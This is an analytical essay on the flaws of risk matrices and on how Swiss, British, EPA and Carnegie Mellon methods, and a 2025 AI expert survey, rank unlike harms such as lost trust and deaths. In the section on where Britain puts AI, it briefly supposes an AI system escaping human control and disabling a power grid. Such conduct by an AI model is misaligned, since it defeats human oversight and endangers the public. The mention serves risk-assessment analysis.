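The scandal scores four times as high as the accident, although its expected loss is less than a third as large. A 0.5% annual chance of 200 deaths is an expected toll of one death a year, so the accident has the larger expected loss as long as a life is valued above $3 million.

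Most of the error comes from the top of the impact scale. Level 5 starts at $3.5 million, so losses of $5 million and $2 billion get the same rating despite a 400-fold difference. The likelihood scale only partly compensates, by shrinking a 120-fold difference in probability to a ratio of 4 to 1, which raises the accident's relative score.

On this scale, an event with less than a 1% chance can score at most 5, however many people it would kill. A likely event with minor impact scores 8. That could be an embarrassment with a 60% chance of costing $200,000, an expected loss of $120,000. A catastrophic AI risk that assessors considered very unlikely would score lower than the embarrassment.

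### When a matrix ranks worse than chance

Giving losses of $5 million and $2 billion the same rating is an example of range compression, the loss of information when harms of very different sizes share a rating. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

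How often risk matrices misrank hazards depends on how likelihood and severity are related. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that part of the analysis assumes the two are independent and evenly spread over their ranges. Errors can become more common when likelihood and severity are correlated. If the correlation is negative, meaning that worse hazards tend to be rarer, the matrix can be less accurate than a random ranking.

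Cox demonstrated this with a grid that has only two levels of frequency and two of severity. A hazard that is low on both counts is a low risk, and one that is high on only one count is a medium risk. He then assumed an exact relationship between the two quantities:

frequency = z − severity

For instance, if z is 0.75 and the line between low and high is at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, and its true risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. The matrix rates it medium, but its true risk is 0.09. With these numbers, every medium-rated hazard has a lower true risk than every low-rated one, so the matrix gets all those comparisons wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

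In a mixed list, frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated, because scandals are frequent and limited while catastrophes are rare and enormous. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same pattern in many fields, since organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. A negative correlation does not guarantee worse-than-random results, which also depend on the exact relationship between frequency and severity and on where the levels begin and end.

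Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data. They took twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood and used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each was, mostly among donors. They based severity ratings on the NHS criteria. Because the frequencies ranged so widely, they used logarithmic scales, with each level about ten times the one below. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1.

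The matrix nevertheless put the real infections in the right order. The Epstein-Barr virus fell in the medium category, and its calculated risk of 90 was higher than that of any infection in the low category. But range compression was severe, as the low category covered calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Cox's reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low.

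Calculating risks instead of using a matrix removes range compression, but the results still depend on a judgement about how severe unlike harms are relative to each other. HIV's calculated risk was only 0.1, far below Epstein-Barr's, because the researchers set its severity at a thousand times that of Epstein-Barr while its frequency was about 900,000 times lower. If they had judged HIV a million times as severe, it would have ranked above Epstein-Barr.

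### Matrices in the oil industry

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel's review of risk matrices in the oil industry. They searched an industry database for papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated one. After removing older papers and repeated examples, they had 30 papers left.

Most of the papers contained inconsistently coloured grids, in which some red cells, meaning action is required, represented less risk than some yellow ones. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also describe a scale whose top level covers every loss above $20 million. BP's Macondo blowout, which cost roughly $50 billion, would get the same rating as a loss just over $20 million.

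Rankings can depend on whether high or low numbers represent the worst outcomes. Five of the 30 papers gave the worst outcomes the lowest numbers, and the others gave them the highest. On five-point scales where 5 is the most likely and the most severe, a rare catastrophe might be rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and an occasional minor embarrassment 3 and 2. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the catastrophe and 6 for the embarrassment, so the embarrassment ranks first. If both scales are reversed, the catastrophe scores 5 times 1, or 5, and the embarrassment 3 times 4, or 12. Low scores are now the most urgent, so the catastrophe ranks first, even though the judgments about both risks are the same.

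The reviewers also found that small changes to the boundaries between levels could produce large changes in the ranking. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But their sample cannot show that matrices make decisions worse, because they examined how the matrices worked, not what companies did with the results.

These errors can also favour the larger, less frequent harm. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard arguably gives both the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak scores higher because each spill is larger. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. A company that used such a grid could overlook a steady run of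 minor AI failures that did more total damage than one large failure.

### How people read a matrix

Even a well-designed matrix can mislead people who misread its scale. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks on a five-level grid or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which one had fallen more after a town took precautions.

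In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and people who read text averaged 7.21, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People who saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner did slightly better than those who read text, averaging 7.75.

In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that each level stood for a fivefold increase. Some saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group scored 7.61 on average and the second scored 10.39. The second group still scored higher when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the labels.

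This is good evidence that numbering levels from 1 to 5 hides how far apart they are. The study may understate how hard it is to read a real register, because participants compared only one or two floods at a time and never had to weigh a flood against a scandal. But few of them had used risk matrices before, and professionals might do better.

Colour can also distort which risks people choose to reduce. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet on this research, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred reductions that changed a risk's colour, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. A manager with the same bias might pay to move a scandal from red to yellow before making a larger cut in a catastrophic risk that stayed red. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people. They also report that the UK's 2020 National Risk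 Register adopted the grid with growing cells.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this criticism but dispute what follows from it. Vatanpour and colleagues argue that drawing up a matrix gets staff talking about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. They say the result should inform a decision but not determine it. They also point out that the mathematical alternatives need data on frequency and severity, which organisations often lack. Frequency data are certainly lacking for the most serious AI risks, which have no record of past disasters.

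A matrix used this way could help even with a mixed list. If a chatbot scandal and a biological weapon are both rated 5, someone might object, and the objection might be more useful than the score. Participants would need to have the descriptions behind the ratings and enough authority to override the ranking.

Instructions for risk matrices often tie ratings to priorities or required action. ProtectUK tells users that a higher rating generally means earlier treatment. According to JPT, most oil companies require action on everything in the red area. COSO describes robust information on risk as a way to decide where resources should go. A matrix meant for discussion can easily end up setting the order in which risks are funded if an organisation's rules use it that way.

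Cox rejects that use, arguing that effective spending on countermeasures cannot be based on the categories in a matrix. To set a budget, a manager also needs to know how much each possible measure would reduce a risk and what it would cost. The expected losses in the example above are more accurate than the scores, but they don't include this information either. Spending $50,000 to prevent the scandal could be better value than spending $20 million to make the accident slightly less likely.

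Krisper goes further than Cox and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Assessors would estimate a range for each quantity, simulate many possible outcomes, and compare the resulting losses with what the organisation will accept. This keeps a $2 billion loss distinct from a $5 million one and shows how uncertain each estimate is. For an AI catastrophe, the ranges could be too wide to give much guidance, but managers would see how wide they were, which they can't see from a likelihood rating of 1.

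### Managing blame instead of the danger

Better arithmetic would not help an organisation that was measuring the wrong thing. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues that organisations were putting more and more effort into protecting themselves from blame. He distinguishes primary risk, the danger an organisation is supposed to deal with, from secondary risk, the danger to the organisation itself if something goes wrong. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or its good name as a result.

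Power argues that concern about reputation undermines an organisation's sense of proportion. Accountants traditionally judged importance mainly by the size of a sum, but a small fine can do great damage if the press picks it up. Since almost anything might threaten a reputation, managers who try to control that threat end up trying to control everything, which takes time away from the primary risk.

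Power traces the rise of reputation management to Shell's 1995 attempt to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage installation, at sea. Shell had calculated that this was the least environmentally harmful way to dispose of it. Campaigners organised a boycott, particularly in Germany, and Shell lost money. Shell concluded that it had failed to explain its reasoning to the public. The option that did the least primary harm, by the company's figures, could still carry the greatest reputational risk.

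Power also describes defensive behaviour that makes information worse. Universities were writing blander references for students, so employers learned less from them and hired consultants to check applicants instead. The press expected accountants and lawyers, mainly to protect themselves, to flood the authorities with reports of possible money laundering. Each choice was rational for the person making it, which is why Power thought no organisation could reverse the trend alone.

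Power's evidence is thin. He calls his reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines impressionistic, and his lecture offers cases rather than measurements of how much organisations spent on each kind of risk. He also concedes that the distinction may not hold for organisations whose main assets are intangible. An audit firm, for example, depends on clients' trust, so protecting its name is part of its core business. US bank supervisors have also had to decide whether a bank's reputation is a risk worth examining separately from its finances.

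AI developers may partly fit this exception, since most customers cannot inspect a model and have to rely on the company behind it. But protecting a developer's reputation can still conflict with protecting the public. A test for weapons uplift protects the public by revealing a dangerous capability, but an alarming result could embarrass the company if it became known. A manager who judged the test by its likely effect on the company's reputation might decide against it or choose an easier one. This is an inference from Power's argument, and no one cited here observed it at an AI company. California's SB 53 would not prevent it, since the law leaves the choice of tests to developers.

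## National risk assessments that add lost trust to deaths

A government has a better reason than a company to include lost trust in a risk list, because people who no longer believe their government may ignore an evacuation order. Switzerland's national risk analysis converts both lost trust and deaths into money and adds them together, so anyone can calculate how many deaths it counts as equal to a given loss of trust. Britain's national risk register combines different kinds of harm without converting them into money.

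The 2025 Swiss risk analysis covers 44 hazards, from hail to armed conflict, but not AI. The civil protection office's report on the results, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz, 2026), mentions AI only as one of several trends that could make system failures and cyberattacks more likely. Any lessons for AI risk lists therefore have to be inferred from the analysis of other hazards.

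### From a scenario to a sum in francs

The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure, which builds on work in several other countries, including the Netherlands. For each hazard, officials outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario, but experts score only the major one. For earthquakes, that means a magnitude of about 6.5 instead of 7.0. The office argues that the enormous damage in extreme scenarios could strongly influence priorities without helping anyone write a contingency plan.

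Trust is a factor even at this early stage, because a major scenario has to meet several criteria from a list that includes serious consequences for confidence in the state or for diplomacy.

Experts then estimate the damage on 12 indicators, which the office chose partly based on what the Swiss constitution protects. Three concern people: deaths, injuries and illness, and the need for assistance. One covers ecosystems and two cover the economy. The remaining six concern society: interrupted supplies, public order, territory, cultural heritage, national reputation and public confidence in government. Damage to national reputation, meaning Switzerland's standing abroad, is a reputational harm, and lost confidence in government is trust erosion.

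Between six and 25 experts attend each workshop. For nine of the indicators, each expert writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that the first number spoken does not influence the other estimates. The experts with the lowest and highest estimates explain their reasons first, everyone may revise, and the group agrees on a value or takes an average. The other three indicators have too many components for this method, so the group estimates them in open discussion.

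Each indicator has eight classes, and each class is about three times as severe as the one below it. Deaths run from ten or fewer in class 1 to more than 10,000 in class 8, and asset losses from CHF 50 million or less to more than CHF 50 billion. This range is much wider than that of a typical company matrix, so there is less range compression. Experts can give an exact figure or just a class. If they choose a class, the office uses a typical value close to the geometric mean of its limits:

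typical value ≈ √(lower limit × upper limit)

Class 5 for deaths covers 300 to 1,000 people, so its typical value is about 550.

The office then converts all the damage into francs. It values a death at CHF 7.4 million, a life-threatening injury at CHF 500,000, a day without an essential good or service at CHF 500 per person, and a square kilometre of damaged ecosystem at CHF 330,000 a year. These values are meant to reflect roughly what society would spend to prevent one more unit of damage. The figure for deaths comes from research on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of accidents and illness. The scenario's total damage is the sum of the 12 amounts.

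### The price of lost confidence

Harm to territory, cultural heritage, reputation and confidence has no unit that the office could price, so experts choose the class whose description fits best. The office then gives the harm the franc value of the same class of asset losses. For example, it values a class 5 loss of confidence at CHF 2.7 billion, the typical value of class 5 asset losses.

| Class | Loss of confidence in government | Value in francs | Equivalent deaths at CHF 7.4 million each |
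|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days, over an issue of medium significance; highly critical press | 27 million | 4 |
| 2 | Up to a few weeks, over an issue of medium significance; isolated demonstrations | 87 million | 12 |
| 3 | Up to a few weeks, over a significant issue; extremely critical press | 270 million | 36 |
| 4 | A few to several weeks, over a significant issue; large demonstrations | 870 million | 118 |
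| 5 | Several weeks, over significant issues; isolated mass demonstrations, even strikes | 2.7 billion | 365 |
| 6 | Several weeks, affecting general confidence; nationwide demonstrations, prolonged strikes | 8.7 billion | 1,180 |
| 7 | Several months, affecting general confidence; general strikes | 27 billion | 3,650 |
| 8 | Lasting and perhaps irreversible; vigilante groups may form | 87 billion | 11,800 |

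The last column is not in the Swiss report but follows from its prices. At those prices, a crisis that killed ten people and led to several weeks of nationwide demonstrations and prolonged strikes would cost about CHF 8.8 billion, while a disaster that killed 1,000 people without any loss of public confidence would cost CHF 7.4 billion. If the two did equal damage otherwise, the crisis would count as worse.

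The Federal Office for Civil Protection cites no study of what people would pay to avoid a loss of confidence. Whoever wrote the class descriptions effectively set the prices by assigning each kind of unrest to a class. A survey might not have produced better figures, since few people could say what several weeks of public distrust would cost them. There is a similar gap in how the office weighs supply failures. It gives food a hundred times the weight of rail transport, and admits that its weights for goods and services have no scientific basis.

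Small differences in wording therefore make a large difference to the estimated damage. Classes 2 and 3 have the same duration and differ mainly in whether the issue is of "medium" significance or simply "significant". That distinction changes the estimate by CHF 183 million, the equivalent of about 25 deaths. If one expert chooses class 5 and another chooses class 6, their estimates differ by CHF 6 billion, the equivalent of more than 800 deaths. The indicator is also supposed to reflect how much of the population loses confidence, but none of the class descriptions mentions a share of the population.

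The classes also don't distinguish deserved from undeserved trust, and the method counts the loss of either as damage. In the nuclear accident scenario, people are furious that such a thing could happen in Switzerland, and some of them may be correcting a mistaken belief that the plants were safe. In the rockfall scenario, confidence falls because so many people die, even though the authorities respond professionally.

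In the Swiss assessment, the number of deaths that a loss of confidence equals depends on which value per death one uses. Putting a loss of confidence in class 5 suggests that it is as bad as about 550 deaths, which are also class 5, but in the total it equals only 365. This is because the office used CHF 5 million per death to set the class boundaries, but adds another CHF 2.4 million per death directly to the total to cover lost labour and consumer spending.

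The rate for converting lost trust into deaths can also change without anyone reconsidering the value of trust. For the 2025 analysis, the office raised the cost of a death from CHF 6.2 million to CHF 7.4 million but did not adjust the confidence classes to match. A class 5 loss of confidence would have equalled about 435 deaths at the old figure, and the new figure reduces that number by about a sixth.

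The top class caps the amount that lost trust can add to the total, but not necessarily the amount that deaths can add. If experts estimated that a disaster would kill 50,000 people, they could enter that number, and the deaths would add CHF 370 billion. Lost trust can add at most CHF 87 billion, whether the state recovers within a decade or collapses. The cap keeps lost trust from outweighing the largest death tolls, but it also means that a collapse of government can count as a catastrophe on that scale only through the deaths and economic losses that follow.

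Some of those consequences could count twice. The office lists tourists avoiding Switzerland as an example of reputational damage, but lost tourism income also reduces economic output, which has its own indicator. The office has a rule against this kind of overlap for ecosystems, but its description of the reputation indicator contains no such rule.

Still, leaving lost trust out of the total amounts to valuing it at zero, which would be hard to defend for a country with months of general strikes. The Swiss figures are arbitrary, but they are at least public, so people who disagree with them can propose others.

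### How much lost trust moves the Swiss ranking

Lost trust probably makes little difference at the top of the Swiss ranking. According to the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz, the damage in a pandemic comes mainly from deaths and shortages of medical supplies, while reduced economic output accounts for almost 90% of the damage in a 12-week electricity shortage. In its commentary on the ten most damaging scenarios, the office singles out loss of trust only for a "dirty bomb" (a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material), where economic losses still matter most.

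The office's published figures put the expected loss from a pandemic at CHF 8.8 billion a year, with one such pandemic about every 30 years, which implies total damage of roughly CHF 264 billion. The same calculation gives about CHF 156 billion for a severe earthquake and CHF 8 billion for a power outage of two to four days. A class 5 loss of confidence would make up about 1% of the pandemic's total and less than 2% of the earthquake's, but about a third of the power outage's. These shares are illustrative and don't use the ratings that experts gave. They suggest that lost trust can change the ranking of medium-sized events far more easily than that of the largest ones.

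The effect could be greatest for attacks that kill few people. In one Swiss scenario, someone poisons about 200 people at a congress with ricin, and 3–5% of them die. The assessment values those six to ten deaths at between CHF 44 million and CHF 74 million. If experts judged that the attack would cause a class 4 loss of confidence, the lost trust would count for at least 11 times as much as the deaths. That weighting might be excessive, or it might reflect terrorists' aims, since they often try to frighten far more people than they can kill.

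The Federal Office for Civil Protection leaves attacks out of its ranking by expected loss because it considers attackers' intentions too unpredictable for a probability. Experts instead rate the plausibility of an attack from 1 to 5, based on signs of intent and on feasibility. The office's *Risk matrix and hazard files* (2026) presents attacks and other malicious events in a separate matrix. Readers can compare the damage from a smallpox attack with that from a drought, but they cannot tell which is the greater risk. An AI-assisted biological attack would be similarly hard to rank against other harms in an AI risk list, whatever price the list put on lost trust.

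For some other hazards, lost trust adds little to the expected loss because the hazards are so rare. A nuclear accident would badly damage Switzerland's reputation, because radiation would cross the border and tourists would stay away, but the office estimates that an accident of this size would happen only once in about 830,000 years. Even if experts gave it the top class for both reputation and confidence, together they would add only about CHF 210,000 to the expected annual loss.

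A rockfall is the most likely exception. *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), the Federal Office for Civil Protection's public brochure, lists it among the ten largest risks by expected loss, and the full report describes a considerable loss of trust. But the rockfall also destroys much of a mountain village and kills many of its inhabitants without warning, so it might have been in the top ten even without the two indicators. Recalculating the ranking without them would show whether it stays there.

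On this evidence, adding reputation to a list does not always push deaths down the ranking. In the earlier company example, the scandal outranked an accident with 200 deaths because the impact scale gave both the top rating. The Swiss method uses a much longer scale and multiplies actual estimates of damage and frequency. Under this method, 200 deaths count as CHF 1.48 billion in damage, more than a class 4 loss of confidence.

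The experts who do the scoring may also distort the results. Of the 265 who contributed to the 2025 analysis, 68% worked in the public sector, and the confidence indicator covers public institutions. Officials might exaggerate a loss of confidence because it would hurt their own organisations (Power's secondary risk), or play it down because they think the public would forgive them. There is no direct evidence of either, and outsiders cannot check whether officials and other experts disagreed because the office does not publish individual estimates.

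Some users need only part of the analysis and can ignore the total. Switzerland's disaster medicine network used the expected numbers of deaths and injuries from selected scenarios to identify priorities for a national action plan. It did not need the franc value assigned to lost confidence. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz says that protecting life has the highest priority in civil protection, but adding up all harms in francs does not give it that priority.

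### Britain scores the worst consequences

The UK's National Risk Register does not add unlike harms together. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. Each gets an impact score from 1 to 5, "driven by the most severe consequences" on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. No dimension is named after trust or reputation, but public confidence probably fits best under behaviour, and national standing under international order.

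The government's wording could mean that a risk is scored on its worst dimension alone or on a blend of its worst few. If only the worst dimension counts, lost trust changes the score only when it rates above every other harm, as in company registers that keep the highest rating. Defining a 5 on each dimension still implies a trade-off between trust and other harms, even though nobody has to put a price on trust.

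In 2026 the British government raised the impact score for water supply failure to 5, because further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services. Water supply failure now shares a cell of the risk matrix with a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The two are unlikely to be equally bad, so the British scores also show range compression. The Swiss method would separate them if their totals differed.

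The British likelihood scale also groups very rare disasters together. Its lowest level covers any event with less than a 0.2% chance of happening over the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. An accident expected once in 3,000 years would therefore get the same likelihood score as one expected once in 830,000 years.

Unlike Switzerland, Britain gives attacks a likelihood and puts them in the same matrix as other risks. It assesses attacks over two years and other risks over five, because threats change quickly. An attack therefore has a higher annual chance than a flood with the same likelihood score. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year.

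### Where Britain puts AI

The biggest difference for AI is that Britain separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk wears away the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses them by a different method in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

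This arrangement suits many of AI's effects on trust. If people slowly lose confidence in what they see and read, there may never be a single event to score. With a separate method, officials don't have to decide whether ten years of declining trust are worse than a flood.

The arrangement works less well for sudden catastrophes involving AI. An attack with a biological weapon built with AI's help would be an acute event, as would an AI system escaping human control and disabling a power grid. The government tries to address this by requiring the officials responsible for each risk to show how chronic risks could worsen acute events. Its guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

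This should work for weapons, because the register already has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the officials responsible for them can take AI into account. Loss of control doesn't fit any entry as clearly, so it could get less attention if each official assumed that someone else was covering it. That is an inference from how the register divides risks, and there is no evidence here that it has happened.

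The register also treats some attacks on trust as acute risks. Its 2026 edition adds an entry on threats to democracy and potential interference. The UK government separately describes how hostile states use disinformation to erode public trust and divide communities. Loss of trust can therefore come under either heading, depending on whether officials attribute it to a hostile state's campaign or to slow change in society.

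### What outsiders can check

The Swiss method is easier to challenge because its parts are public. The office's file on each hazard gives a class for every indicator, and the methodology gives the price of every class. A critic who thinks confidence is worth half as much can recalculate the totals, and one who objects to pricing it at all can remove it. Someone who copies only the total leaves out much of the information needed to do this, as also happens with the ratings in a company register.

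The British matrix is simpler and does not imply that trust can be measured precisely in francs. But a risk's position in the matrix does not show which dimension accounts for its score. The government attributed the higher score for water to essential services. Without that explanation, a reader could not tell whether the score reflected deaths, lost public confidence or interrupted water supplies.

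## Expert rankings of unlike harms, from the EPA to AI

In 1987, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked the same problems separately for each of four kinds of harm and never merged the rankings. Switzerland, by contrast, converts unlike harms into money, and Britain gives each problem a single score. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a method in which participants see all the harms side by side and decide for themselves how much each one matters. Saeri and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI experts instead used a single five-level severity scale for harms as different as lost trust and mass death.

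### Four rankings instead of one

For a study called *Unfinished Business*, about 75 of the EPA's career managers and experts spent about nine months comparing 31 environmental problems, according to *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987). This is an insider's account, because Morgenstern directed the EPA office that published the study. The problems mostly corresponded to existing programmes and laws, because the EPA wanted the results to inform decisions about those programmes.

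Four work groups each covered one type of risk: cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and "welfare", which meant losses such as poor visibility and damaged materials. Nobody ranked the four types by importance or added them together.

EPA kept the rankings apart because it had no common unit. It could express economic damage in dollars and compare cancer risks by counting cases, but it had no agreed unit for health in general or for ecological damage. Morgenstern asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness today. Even with perfect estimates of both, people would still have to decide how much each one matters.

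The estimates were far from perfect. For example, EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same group. The experts had to guess whether the 30 accounted for a small part of the danger or most of it. Morgenstern describes the results as expert opinion more than objective analysis, although the participants were confident in their rankings by the end.

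No problem ranked high for all four types of risk, and none ranked low for all four.

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| High for three types, or at least medium for all four | Common air pollutants, ozone depletion, pesticide residues on food |
| High for cancer and other illness, low for ecology and welfare | Indoor radon, consumer products, workers' exposure to chemicals |
| High for ecology and welfare, low for both kinds of illness | Global warming, surface water pollution, damage to wetlands and estuaries |
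| Medium or low throughout | Hazardous waste sites, leaking storage tanks |

In a merged ranking, the order of radon and global warming would have depended on how much weight EPA gave to ecosystems compared with human health. Separate rankings left that choice to whoever set the budget. They were also less useful for budgeting, because radon and wetland protection compete for the same money.

### Estimated risk, spending and public opinion

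The EPA's spending and staff time did not match the rankings well. Indoor air pollution, global warming, pesticides and consumer products were among the problems that posed relatively high risks but received little effort. Hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks received a lot of effort despite medium or low risks.

Morgenstern found that EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its experts' estimates. In national polls, people worried most about chemical waste, water pollution, chemical plant accidents and air pollution, and much less about indoor air and global warming. The match was imperfect, because EPA had neglected accidental chemical releases, a high-risk problem that also worried the public.

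Public opinion may have influenced spending partly through Congress. GAO, Congress's audit office, attributed some of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental laws that governed EPA. Each law had its own philosophy and standards, which left the agency little freedom to set priorities by risk. Spending can therefore differ from experts' estimates of risk, but these findings do not show that a mixed list causes the difference. Before this exercise, EPA had rarely compared its programmes with each other.

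Some of the mismatch may also have been justified. The experts ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because EPA was already spending heavily on it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from industry and cities but not of hazardous waste, where risks seemed low even without a long history of spending.

The study also left out the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that EPA should shift money to the neglected problems, reasoning that the first measures against a problem are usually the cheapest and most effective, but conceded that nobody had done the analysis. The agency's head, William Reilly, later asked outside advisers to review the study and compare the risks again using newer data, which led to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

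Some observers argued instead that as EPA got better at measuring health effects, it paid too little attention to harms it could not quantify, such as ecological damage. The work groups on ecology and welfare also felt that EPA had neglected their subjects. Loss of public trust is similarly hard to quantify, so requiring numbers for each harm on an AI risk list might leave work on trust underfunded. This concern is the opposite of the worry that a mixed list will take effort away from catastrophes.

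### Ranking with every harm in view

Dissatisfaction with earlier rankings led to the Carnegie Mellon method. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) complained that organisers had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking.

Their solution divides the work between experts and the people who do the ranking. Experts choose the risks and the attributes that matter, such as deaths, injuries and how well science understands the danger. They then describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout. In a typical session, participants use the sheets in four steps:

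1. Each person ranks the risks after reading about them.
2. Each person ranks the attributes by importance, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks.
3. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
4. Each person produces a final ranking, which may differ from the group's.

The calculated ranking lets people check their intuition. Someone who says deaths matter most but ranks a frightening, rarely fatal risk first will see the conflict and can change either answer.

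Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Florig and colleagues had prepared descriptions of 22 such risks. The managers' overall judgements were reasonably consistent with the calculated rankings, both for individuals and for groups. People produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about the importance of the attributes.

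People may have agreed because some of the risks were worse than others in most respects. If a risk causes more deaths, injuries and distress than another, it ranks higher whatever weight a person gives to each. Agreement is harder on a mixed AI list, since a scandal is far more likely than a weapons attack but far less deadly. The school risks were also all threats to students' health and safety, so nobody had to weigh an injury against the school's reputation. Even so, consistency and agreement were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks.

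Homeland security was a harder test because its hazards do many kinds of damage. In 2012, 26 members of the American public ranked ten hazards in three workshops, using sheets that covered 17 attributes, including deaths, economic losses and disruption of government services. They put pandemic influenza first and cyberattacks last, and generally ranked natural disasters above terrorism. Their rankings became more alike during the day, and in one workshop the average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77.

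The groups agreed least about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. People disagreed mainly about how likely it was. Some noted that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought that one eventually would. AI catastrophes are also without precedent, so they could divide people in the same way, and better descriptions of the harm would not settle the disagreement.

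*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared rankings produced by this method with answers from a nationally representative survey, in which people responded more intuitively. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. But the method is slow. The homeland security workshops took five or six hours to rank ten hazards. A ranking also gives only the order of the risks, not how far apart they are.

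### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which let experts revise their ratings after each anonymous round. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The list of 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It has seven groups:

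- discrimination and toxic content (three risks);
- privacy and security (two);
- misinformation (two);
- malicious use (three);
- human–computer interaction (two);
- social, economic and environmental harm (six);
- failures and limitations of AI systems (six).

This is a mixed list by the definition used here, because weapons have the same rank as "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer share a basic set of facts. One entry, overreliance, covers people who trust AI systems too much, and another covers the mistrust that may result from systems nobody can explain.

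A developer's damaged reputation is not one of the 24 risks and comes up only in a separate question about who is vulnerable to each risk. Saeri and colleagues report that experts typically rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, and attribute this to liability, reputational harm and regulation. Experts rated AI users and other affected people, who bear the direct harm, as more vulnerable. But they considered developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers, most responsible for prevention.

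Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. An expert who expected substantial harm but feared something much worse might put 70 points on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5.

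A rubric defined each level for ten areas of harm. These are four of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |
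| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, social unrest | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or misinformation affecting thousands | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
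| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most | Slight irregularities at most |

### What the rubric treats as equal

The rubric, like a company's consequence table, implies trade-offs that few people would defend. It puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million loss, and it rates election interference as "minor", alongside non-fatal injuries.

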